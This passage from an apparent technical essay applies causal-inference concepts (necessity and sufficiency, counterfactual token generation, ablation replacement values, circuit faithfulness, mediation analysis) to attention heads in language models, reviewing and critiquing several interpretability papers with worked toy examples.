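- *Probability of necessity (PN):* among cases with the head intact and a right answer, the share in which the answer would have been wrong without the head. All four prompts qualify, and only prompt 1 would have gone wrong, so PN = 1/4.
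- *Probability of sufficiency (PS):* among cases with the head ablated and a wrong answer, the share in which restoring the head would have made the answer right. Only prompt 1 qualifies, and the head does restore it, so PS = 1.
- *Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS):* among all cases, the share in which the answer is right with the head and wrong without it. This is again prompt 1 alone, so PNS = 1/4.

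The PS of 1 rests on a single prompt, so it would be unwise to call the head "sufficient" on this evidence.

In medicine, researchers can't count these cases and can usually only put bounds on how common they are. The two drugs have identical trial results, but the one that does nothing has a PNS of 0, while the one that cures half of the patients and harms the rest has a PNS of 0.5. The trial results are consistent with any value from 0 to 0.5. For a head, researchers can run both versions of each prompt and count the cases.

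Interpretability researchers often use "necessary" and "sufficient" more loosely. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that three types of heads are both sufficient and necessary for a task in which the model must infer a rule. The heads count as sufficient because changing their outputs altered the model's responses in a predictable way. The evidence for necessity is that ablating more and more heads together, starting with the most influential, soon brought the probability of the right answer to zero. This is strong evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't measure the share of prompts on which any one head is decisive.

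*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) tests heads one at a time. To test necessity, it removes a head's output and checks whether the right answer becomes less probable. To test sufficiency, it takes the head's output from a prompt that asks for some information and injects it into a control prompt that has the same context but asks something else. The head counts as sufficient if the first prompt's answer becomes more probable. This test is demanding, but it differs from Pearl's probability of sufficiency (PS), which is about restoring the head on the prompt where its absence caused the error.

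### Choosing heads by an estimated probability

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, use PNS to decide which heads to modify so that a model writes less toxic text. They regard the exact probability as infeasible to compute because it requires counterfactuals. Instead, they rank heads by a lower bound on its logarithm, which they estimate without changing any head:

1. They run labelled toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and record each head's output z.
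2. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, on the recorded outputs. Its summary c, a list of 32 numbers, stands for what the heads have in common, such as the topic and style of the sentence.
3. They fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from z and c, with coefficients β and γ and error variance σ².
4. They compute the head's score from the fitted model, where i runs over the sentences and a bar marks an average:

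score = (1 / 2σ²) Σ_i [ b_i² + 2 b_i g_i ],  with b_i = β · (z_i − z̄) and g_i = γ · (c_i − c̄)

Broadly, a head scores well if its output helps to predict the label. This evidence is on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, with an added assumption about common causes. In the earlier example, two heads both detect a repeated name, but only one affects the answer. They would get the same score because their recorded outputs are identical. Wang and colleagues don't claim to identify the model's full causal structure, and they warn that the chosen heads may be the wrong ones if c misses a common cause.

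The claim that PNS is infeasible to compute is too strong. PNS is defined for a treatment with two values, so one must first choose what replaces the head's output, but it can then be estimated by counting prompts. The main obstacle is compute, because Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads and judging toxicity requires generating a passage for each head and prompt instead of reading off one logit difference.

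Wang and colleagues got better causal evidence by masking the top-ranked heads of Llama 3 8B and scoring the text it then produced on ToxiGen, a set of sentences about social groups. They scored the text with Detoxify, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. For comparison, they masked the heads whose outputs best allowed a simple probe to recognise toxic text.

| Heads masked | Toxicity, heads ranked by PNS bound | Toxicity, heads ranked by probe |
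|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 0.244 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 0.258 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 0.237 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 0.239 |

With the PNS ranking, toxicity falls steadily, by 16.4% in total. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, rises moderately, from 13.0 to 16.1. With the probe ranking, it rises to 30.5. So the bound picks out heads that affect toxicity. But these are average effects of groups of heads, so they don't show that any head is necessary or sufficient on particular prompts.

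To reduce toxicity, Wang and colleagues shifted the heads' outputs in the direction that separates non-toxic from toxic sentences, rather than removing the heads. They tested this on three datasets with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In all 12 combinations, toxicity was lower with their choice of heads than with the probe's choice. The gaps ranged from 0.011 to 0.053, and the largest, for Qwen-7B, is the "5.34%" in the abstract. Several gaps are smaller than the spread reported alongside them. Steering hardly worked on the larger Vicuna-13B, where four settings gave scores between 0.204 and 0.215, compared with 0.213 for the unmodified model.

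The choice of heads clearly mattered in one control experiment on Llama 3 8B. With a variant of the method that adapts the shift to each input, steering 36 random heads lowered toxicity only from 0.250 to 0.245, while steering 36 heads chosen by the PNS bound lowered it to 0.173. Human ratings point the same way but are less informative. Two of the authors rated 60 outputs per method without knowing which method had produced each one, and the two ways of choosing heads differed by about one output in 60. In the main setting for Llama 3 8B, with 36 heads, steering also lowered accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 51.4% to 46.7%.

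Wang and colleagues also say their selection is seven times faster than training probes, but the times they give are 6 and 27 seconds, a factor of 4.5. In the abstract of the July 2026 version, they mention only "a speedup".

### Generated text needs the same random draws

Toxicity is a property of generated text, and language models usually generate text by drawing each token at random from the predicted probabilities. If a model writes an insult with a head intact and a compliment with the head ablated, the difference may be due to the head or to different random draws. The unit must therefore include both the prompt and the random draws. If u denotes the draws, the potential outcome becomes Y_x,u(h).

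The Gumbel-max construction makes the draws explicit. For each possible token w at step t, the sampler draws a noise value u_t(w) from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the token's logit ℓ_t(w). The token with the highest total wins:

next token = argmax_w [ ℓ_t(w) + u_t(w) ]

This sampling method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Once the noise is fixed, the whole text is a deterministic function of the prompt. To find the counterfactual text, we ablate the head, recompute the logits and reuse the same noise.

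Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, implement this by storing the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes far less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. They wanted to change a word in the middle of a text and regenerate the rest. Reusing the original seed would not work there, because the first new token would get the noise that belonged to the first token of the original text. Reusing the seed is enough for an ablation that reruns the same prompt from the start, provided the sampler draws the same number of random numbers at each step.

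In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve. With new random draws, the story diverged after a few words. With the original draws, it stayed the same for longer, then diverged and ended happily instead of sadly. Because the draws were the same, the name must have caused that difference by affecting the model's predictions. In a larger test, they replaced single tokens in answers by this model and Ministral-8B-Instruct to 2,000 questions. The rest of the answer stayed closer to the original with the original draws than with new ones.

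Often nobody has stored the draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to infer them from the text. At each step, the token in the text must have had the highest total of logit plus noise. They draw a value for this highest total, then draw a lower total for every other token, and subtract the logits to get the noise. Many noise values are compatible with the same text, so the method gives a distribution of counterfactual texts instead of a single one.

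They used it to look for side effects of several ways of modifying GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. One edit was supposed to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome. On Wikipedia openings unrelated to the Louvre, edits of this kind, the most precise method they tried, changed about 10–15% of the text. In 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals put the museum in Rome, and other details often changed too. A sentence crediting Bernard le Gendre with founding it in 1308 became one about Pope Hadrian in 1108. None of these modifications ablates a single head, but the same procedure would work for such an ablation.

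Gumbel-max is one way of drawing tokens, and the choice of method affects the counterfactual. Suppose a model gives "tea", "milk" and "juice" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 with a head intact, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 with that head ablated. A simpler sampler draws one number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the words in order. If the draw is 0.65, the intact model outputs "milk", whose share runs from 0.4 to 0.7. After ablation, milk's share runs from 0.2 to 0.6, so the same draw gives "juice". With Gumbel-max, if the intact model outputs "milk", the ablated model does too, because ablation raises milk's logit as much as juice's and lowers tea's relative to both.

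Both samplers give the same probabilities before and after the ablation, so you couldn't tell them apart from freshly sampled text, however much you had. This is what Ravfogel and colleagues mean when they write that interventional data can't determine the counterfactual. The head's average effect on the chance of "milk" is the same with either sampler. But PNS, the share of draws for which the model writes "milk" with the head and something else without it, is 0.1 with the simple sampler and 0 with Gumbel-max. An exact PNS for toxic text would also depend on the sampler.

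Gumbel-max tends to preserve the original text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that it always raises the counterfactual probability of the observed token. Chatzi and colleagues mostly treat this stability as an advantage, but they cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that its appropriateness depends on the application. Gumbel-max needs no justification when the model's software actually samples this way, but it is an assumption about how the text was generated when Ravfogel and colleagues apply it to text from an ordinary sampler.

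### Are counterfactual claims unverifiable?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues take a much more sceptical view of counterfactuals in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They write that claims about what the model would have done on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They place ablation and patching on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder, and say that evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on the next.

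The four-prompt table seems to contradict this, because we can ablate the head and run prompt 1 to see what the model would have answered without it. The usual gap between the rungs arises because a trial measures average effects but not individual ones. For a head, we can measure the effect on each prompt and compute the average from those.

Joshi and colleagues partly accept this. Their running example is a model that complied with a harmful request, and they ask which change to its activations would have made it refuse. On the top rung, they allow the conclusion that the intervention would have caused refusal on this forward pass, but not that it would do so on other inputs. Their formal definition of a counterfactual also requires only that all other external factors stay fixed, and for a logit difference on a given prompt, the network has none.

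The paper's appendix distinguishes activations from representations, which offers a way to reconcile the two views. An activation is a quantity in the model's own computation, such as a head's output. A representation is computed from activations by a further map, often a learned one, in the hope that the result corresponds to a concept. We can ask about an activation, for example whether the model would have refused if this head's output had been zero, or about a concept, for example whether it would have refused if it hadn't represented the request as harmful.

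In an invented example, a head outputs two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the model refuses when the score 3a₁ + a₂ − 2 is positive. In all the prompts collected so far, both numbers are 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so a probe could use either number to detect harmful requests. On one harmful request, the score is 2 and the model refuses.

| What "had the head not registered harm" is taken to mean | Refusal score | Result |
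|---|---|---|
| Set a₁ to 0 | −1 | complies |
| Set a₂ to 0 | 1 | refuses |
| Set both to 0 | −2 | complies |

All three results are correct, and anyone can verify each with one forward pass. But they imply different answers to the question about the concept, because the prompts don't determine which number, if either, represents harm. Better prompts could help. If a₂ were also 1 for harmless questions about dangerous subjects, it would look more like a topic detector. Joshi and colleagues have this kind of controlled supervision in mind when they write that nobody can separate sentiment from topic without examples in which one changes and the other doesn't.

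The sceptical claim is sound for counterfactuals about concepts but, on the evidence of the four-prompt table, wrong for counterfactuals about activations. Joshi and colleagues misclassify one of their own examples. They treat the claim that a set of components was necessary on a specific input x₀ as counterfactual and beyond the reach of ordinary interventional evidence. They define necessity here as the output changing when the components are set to zero. This is a statement about activations, and two forward passes decide it. They add that the claim requires a structural model specifying what is held fixed, which the network itself provides.

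Their objection to calling such a set *the* mechanism is stronger, since other components might produce the same behaviour. They also leave open when activation patching coincides with a true counterfactual, and whether one can construct tasks where interventional and counterfactual answers provably differ. Patching a fixed value into a head gives the exact activation counterfactual for a logit difference, but for sampled text it does so only with the original random draws and the original sampler. The "milk" example is a simple case where the interventional probabilities are identical but the counterfactuals differ.

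## Choosing the value that replaces a head's output

A head's effect on a prompt, Y_x(h_x) − Y_x(h′), depends on the replacement value h′ as much as on the head. Saying that a head was "removed" doesn't specify h′, because the residual stream receives some vector from the head in every run, even if the vector is all zeros. Removal therefore has multiple versions, which violates Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption. Similarly, researchers can't estimate the effect of losing ten kilos on survival without specifying how the weight was lost, because weight loss from dieting, surgery and cancer has very different effects.

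For a head, stating h′ solves the problem of versions. Choosing h′ is harder, because each choice answers a different question.

### Six replacement values

Suppose a head outputs a single number, which is 3, 4 and 8 on three prompts, and the logit difference falls by 1 for each unit of distance between the replacement and the head's usual output. In this invented example, six common ways of choosing the replacement give six different average drops in the logit difference.

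| Method | Replacement value | Question | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What if the head added nothing to the stream? | 5.0 |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output, here 5 | What if the head gave its average output on every prompt? | 2.0 |
| Resampling | Its output on a prompt drawn at random from the three | What if the head had read some other prompt of this kind? | 2.2 |
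| Matched prompt | Its output on a partner prompt that differs in one respect, here always 1 lower | What if the head had read a prompt that differed only in that respect? | 1.0 |
| Added noise | Its usual output plus or minus 0.5 | How precise does the head's output have to be? | 0.5 |
| Learned constant | The fixed value that does the least damage on average, here 4 | How well could the model do if this output carried no information about the prompt? | 1.7 |

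All six losses are correct causal effects on the same prompts. The methods also give different losses on single prompts. On the second prompt, the loss is 1 with mean ablation and 0 with the learned constant.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the prompt. Zero, mean and learned-constant ablation and resampling are all total. Using the head's output on a matched prompt is only a partial ablation, since the two prompts usually differ in only a few tokens and the replacement keeps most of the same information. Matched prompts make the comparison precise, but someone has to design them, and for many behaviours it's unclear how. The similarity between the two prompts can also change how much the head's effect depends on other heads.

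Zero ablation also removes the part of a head's output that is the same on every prompt, whereas mean ablation and resampling remove only what varies between prompts. Every answer in the indirect object task is a name, so a head might push the model towards names in general by the same amount on every prompt, and only zero ablation would remove that effect.

### One circuit, many scores

The choice of replacement also affects the scores that researchers give to whole circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. A common score ablates everything outside the circuit and reports how much of the behaviour is left:

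score = 100 × (logit difference with the rest ablated) / (logit difference of the full model)

Wang, Variengien and colleagues had reported 87% for their indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. They had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over their corrupted prompts. Miller and colleagues rescored the same circuit with different choices:

- Ablating the connections between components, instead of their whole outputs, raised the score. With connections at specific token positions, which best matches the circuit as its discoverers described it, the median was well over 100%.
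- Resampling gave lower scores than averages did, though for connections the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at the positions specified by the circuit, lowered the score.
- Averaging over more corrupted prompts raised it.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the ablated model preferred the wrong name.

The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 89%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. In GPT-2 small the second calculation also gave substantially higher scores. It is sensitive to prompts where the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the divisor is then close to zero, and a few prompts had scores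 of tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

A circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which sport an athlete plays shows one reason for such differences. Only three sports are possible, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Accuracy was about a third when Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with averages, but 0% when they used outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those outputs supplied a wrong answer.

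Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from short programs, so that the correct circuit was known. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling preserves it, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection can be left out. An earlier study had tested search methods that used resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and had penalized them for missing connections. When the methods were scored against the resampling circuit instead, all three scored perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a best circuit only when the ablation and the metric are also specified.

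### Missing information and misleading information

Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the head's output carried about the prompt. *Spoofing* is the arrival of false information, as with the athletes, or of a signal that conflicts with everything else in the stream. They argue that a measure of importance should capture deletion and as little spoofing as possible, so they look for the constant a* that does the least damage:

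a* = argmin_a E[ L( M(x; H = a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; H = a) is its prediction with the head's output set to a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. Let g(a) be the average loss for a constant a. In a total ablation, the replacement is independent of the prompt, so the expected loss is an average of values of g and can't be lower than the smallest one. In the three-prompt example, resampling draws 3, 4 or 8. The corresponding values of g are 2, 1.7 and 3, so the expected loss is their average, 2.2.

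Li and Janson applied the methods to the heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, one component at a time. They found a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched-prompt results | Learned constant's loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
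| Resampling | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Learned constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

Apart from zero ablation, the methods rank components in a fairly similar order, but the effect sizes they produce differ far more. For the median component, zero ablation gave nine times the loss that the learned constant did, so most of the loss from zero ablation can't be due to missing information. A ranking of heads is therefore safer to carry over from one study to another than a percentage.

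In a related experiment on GPT-2 XL, a learned constant showed more clearly than noise which layers mattered for recalling facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The standard method adds noise to the subject's token vectors and then restores the original output of a few layers at a time. Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability with noise, but up to 42.6% when a learned constant was used instead. For a stretch of middle layers that probably play little part, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

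Circuits provide weaker evidence for using learned constants. When learned constants replaced the excluded parts, searching for a better indirect object circuit of the same size as the hand-found one reduced the loss by only 29%. With the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84–85% lower loss than the hand-found one. Li and Janson count the smaller improvement in favour of learned constants, since the hand-found circuit arguably contains the important parts. But this assumes the hand-found circuit is largely right, which is one of the claims ablations are supposed to test.

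The learned constant also measures only how much worse the model does when the head's output is fixed at its best constant value. If a head gives the same output on every prompt, the best constant is that output and the measured loss is zero, however badly the model would do without the head. The definition also does not restrict a* to values that the head produces.

### Values that no prompt would produce

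Positivity is the condition that every unit could get each treatment. Its counterpart for heads is realism, meaning that h′ should be a value the head could produce while the rest of the model is in its usual state for this prompt. When positivity fails in medicine, researchers have no data on the treatment for patients who could not get it. In a network, researchers can still measure an effect when h′ is unrealistic. But training does not directly shape how the model behaves in states that no text produces, so the measurement may be weak evidence of how the intact model finds its answers.

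Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that unrealistic states are hard to avoid. Suppose a model's natural internal vectors fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two of them at the edge, c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r). Keep the first coordinate of the first vector and the second coordinate of the second. The result is c + (r, r), at a distance from the centre of

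√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

which is outside the disc. In general, swapping coordinates always stays inside the natural region only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values also occurs naturally. Among convex regions, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes has this property. If one coordinate limits the values that another can take, some swap will lead outside.

The argument also applies when the coordinates are whole heads. Heads A and B from the earlier example both output 1 when a name repeats and 0 otherwise, so their natural states are (0, 0) and (1, 1). On a prompt without a repeated name, do(A = 1) produces the unnatural state (1, 0), but this intervention revealed that A has no effect on the answer. A strict ban on unnatural states would rule out the experiments that separate the effects of correlated heads, so a departure from natural states matters only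 if it affects the conclusion.

Grant and colleagues measured departures for three methods, all applied to the residual stream and not to single heads:

- In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they added the difference between the average vectors of two conditions.
- In the same model, they replaced vectors with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a vector from a small number of learned directions.
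- In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, they swapped a learned subspace between prompts. The method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the subspace so that swapping it changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts.

They compared the changed vectors with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For every method, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural vectors. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

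### Harmless and harmful departures

Changing an activation from h to h + v does not affect a layer's output if v is in the null space of the layer's weight matrix W, because then Wv = 0 and W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a quantity, changing it from 2 to 7 does not affect the answer, even if 7 never occurs. The change could still matter for a claim about an intermediate step.

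For a harmful case, Grant and colleagues construct a network with four inputs and three units, which answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

A researcher tries to turn B inputs into A inputs by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Values | Units 1, 2, 3 | Answer |
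|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second A input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First B input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second B input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B input, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Average of the A inputs | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |

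Both shifts give the intended answer, but the first works through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so its success doesn't show how the network normally recognises A. The last row, which follows from the same equations, shows a risk of mean ablation. The average of two natural A inputs is not itself a natural input, and the network classifies it as B.

The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network with a third answer, C, the first shifted input still gives A while a separate context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the shifted input gives C, although natural inputs give C only when the context value exceeds 1.25.

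To reduce such departures, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss. For each swap, they average natural vectors that already have the combination of properties the swap should produce. The term penalises the distance and the angle between the swapped vector and this average. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term brought the swapped vectors closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate.

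They then trained a small network on artificial data with ten classes and applied the penalty only to the dimensions that matter for the answer. The earth mover's distance along those dimensions fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, while both versions succeeded on more than 99% of swaps. Subspaces trained with the penalty also transferred better to classes left out of their training.

These results are modest, since the better transfer comes only from artificial data. Grant and colleagues say that smaller departures reduce but don't eliminate the risk of activating hidden pathways. The penalty also needs examples labelled according to the hypothesis being tested, and it can't help with patching a whole head because there is no subspace to train.

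### A patch through a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already found a hidden pathway in a trained model. They explain it with a network that copies its input x. The hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with x but is disconnected from the output. They call the second unit dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

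We run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x′ = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. The hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x′ = 5. The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected unit and reaches the output through the dormant one. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output.

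In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They used DAS in two places between the heads that send this information and the heads that use it. One was inside the feed-forward sublayer of the ninth of 12 layers, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. To test for the illusion, they removed the part of each direction that was disconnected from later computation. For the feed-forward sublayer, they removed the part in the null space of its output matrix, and for the residual stream, the part that three of the later heads can't read through their queries.

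| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the average logit difference changed sign. Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly helped the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part, while the direction in the stream kept nearly all of its effect.

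Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the test also flags the third unit of the copying network, although everyone agrees that this unit carries the signal. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a component in the null space of the output weights, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along only the remaining component, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. Natural vectors often vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction may well include a null-space component.

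They also read the GPT-2 result differently. They think a direction that flips 4.2% of the answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, looks like a failure to find anything. The fall in the logit difference can mislead because moving the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often contribute to the same task, and three with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

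The reply shows that a large disconnected part doesn't prove an illusion, but other evidence also points to one in GPT-2. Patching the whole layer had no helpful effect, and Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which contain no learned mechanism. They concede that the layer might contain two signals that normally cancel, but think this unlikely. Whatever we call the phenomenon, the patch is poor evidence that the intact model sends the order of the names through this layer.

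Heads are less exposed to this problem. The feed-forward layer's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of its input dimensions are disconnected from the output. A head's output matrix in GPT-2 small maps 64 numbers to 768 and will usually have no null space. But single heads may carry too little of the signal to patch. When Wu and colleagues used DAS on each head of the ninth layer separately, no head flipped any answers. Even the two most important heads together flipped fewer than 20% of answers, compared with about 70% for the residual stream.

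### Checking a replacement

The cheapest check is to repeat the experiment with several replacement values, since the pattern of results is informative:

| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Large effect with zero, small with the mean and with matched prompts | The head's output varies little between prompts, but later layers rely on it |
| Large effect with resampling, small with a learned constant | The replacement misleads the model, and the head supplies little that it would miss |
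| Similar effects with every method | The finding doesn't depend on the choice of replacement |

A second check is to compare the patched state's distance from natural states with the distances between natural states. This should include the residual stream after the patch, because a head's output can be natural by itself but not in combination with the outputs of other heads. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any departure outside the null space and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

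Distance alone can't separate good patches from bad ones, though. In the copying network, natural states have the form (x, 0, x). Patching the third unit from input 5 into the run on input 1 gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the nearest natural state. The patch through the dormant unit gives (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.45 away. A better warning sign for that patch is that it activates the second unit, which is 0 on every natural input.

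Patching unrelated heads in the same way shows how much damage comes from disturbing the model in general. If patching a head with no known role in the task typically removes 0.3 of the logit difference, a loss of 0.4 from patching the head under study is weak evidence that it has a special role. The control heads should come from the same layer or a nearby one, and patching them should move the residual stream by a similar distance, since a larger shift is likely to do more damage whichever head it comes from. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, a researcher can patch every head and compare the effect of the head under study with all the others.

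## Splitting an effect into the part that passes through a head and the part that does not

Replacing Mary and John in a prompt with unrelated names affects the model's answer through many components at once. Mediation analysis splits this effect into a part that passes through one chosen head and a part that does not. The change of prompt is the treatment, the head's output is the mediator, and the logit difference is the outcome.

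### Four runs

Let 1 stand for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one, which serves as "no treatment". M(1) and M(0) are the head's outputs on the two prompts, and Y(a, m) is the logit difference when the model reads prompt a under do(H = m). The analysis needs four runs, shown here with invented results.

| Prompt | Head's output | Notation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Y(1, M(1)) | 3 |
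| Corrupted | Corrupted | Y(0, M(0)) | 0 |
| Clean | Corrupted | Y(1, M(0)) | 2 |
| Corrupted | Clean | Y(0, M(1)) | 0.5 |

The first two are ordinary runs, and the other two each need a patch. All four score the same two tokens, "Mary" and "John", although the corrupted prompt mentions neither. Subtracting the results gives the effects:

| Effect | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 3 − 0 = 3 | The whole difference between the two prompts |
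| Total indirect effect | 3 − 2 = 1 | The loss when only the head has its corrupted output |
| Pure direct effect | 2 − 0 = 2 | The gain from the clean prompt while the head keeps its corrupted output |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | The gain when only the head has its clean output |
| Total direct effect | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | The loss from the corrupted prompt while the head keeps its clean output |

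"Direct" only means that the effect doesn't pass through this head. In GPT-2 small it may well pass through some of the other 143.

The total indirect effect and the pure direct effect always add up to the total effect, because the run they share cancels out:

[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] = 1 + 2 = 3

The pure indirect effect (0.5) and the total direct effect (2.5) also add up to the total effect of 3. The two pure effects add up to only 2.5, and the missing 0.5 is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example by Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. The drug and the activated proteins are each useless without the other, so both pure effects are zero even though the treatment works.

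Mechanistic Validity's *A06 — Do-Calculus Mediation (NDE / NIE)* states that the total effect is the sum of a direct and an indirect effect, but it measures both from the unchanged prompt, so they need not add up to the total. Starting from the clean prompt in the example, its formulas give an indirect effect of 2 − 3 = −1 and a direct effect of 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. These sum to −3.5, but the total effect is −3. The page then takes the indirect effect divided by the total effect as the fraction that the head mediates, which is unsafe when interaction is large. The page does warn that interactions can stop the effects of separate paths from adding up.

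The split also depends on what differs between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that track which leader the sentence names, but it will miss a component that makes the model answer with a country, since the correct answer to both prompts is a country.

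### Two worlds that no patient can be in

In medicine, the third run is not normally possible. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The pure direct effect compares untreated patients with the same patients on the drug, taking only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. To find that amount, a doctor would have to observe each patient untreated and then start again with the same patient on the drug. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, says that such repeat testing is rarely feasible.

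Researchers therefore add an assumption. If patients' outcomes on the drug at each level of aspirin, Y(1, m), are independent of the aspirin they would take without it, M(0), then averages from separate groups are enough:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_m E[Y(1, m)] · P(M(0) = m)

The independence only has to hold among patients with the same measured characteristics. But it still relates a world where the patient takes the drug to one where the same patient doesn't, so statisticians call it a cross-world assumption.

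An invented example shows what can go wrong. In two populations, nobody recovers without a certain drug, and everyone who gets it also takes aspirin unless a trial stops them.

| Population | Share | Takes aspirin without the drug | Recovers on the drug alone | Recovers on both | Recovers on the drug with their untreated aspirin use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | half | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A | half | no | yes | no | yes |
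| B | half | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | half | no | no | yes | no |

A trial that randomises both the drug and aspirin gives identical results for A and B. In each population, half of the patients given only the drug recover, as do half of those given both. The formula gives 50% for both populations, but the true figure is 100% in A and 0% in B.

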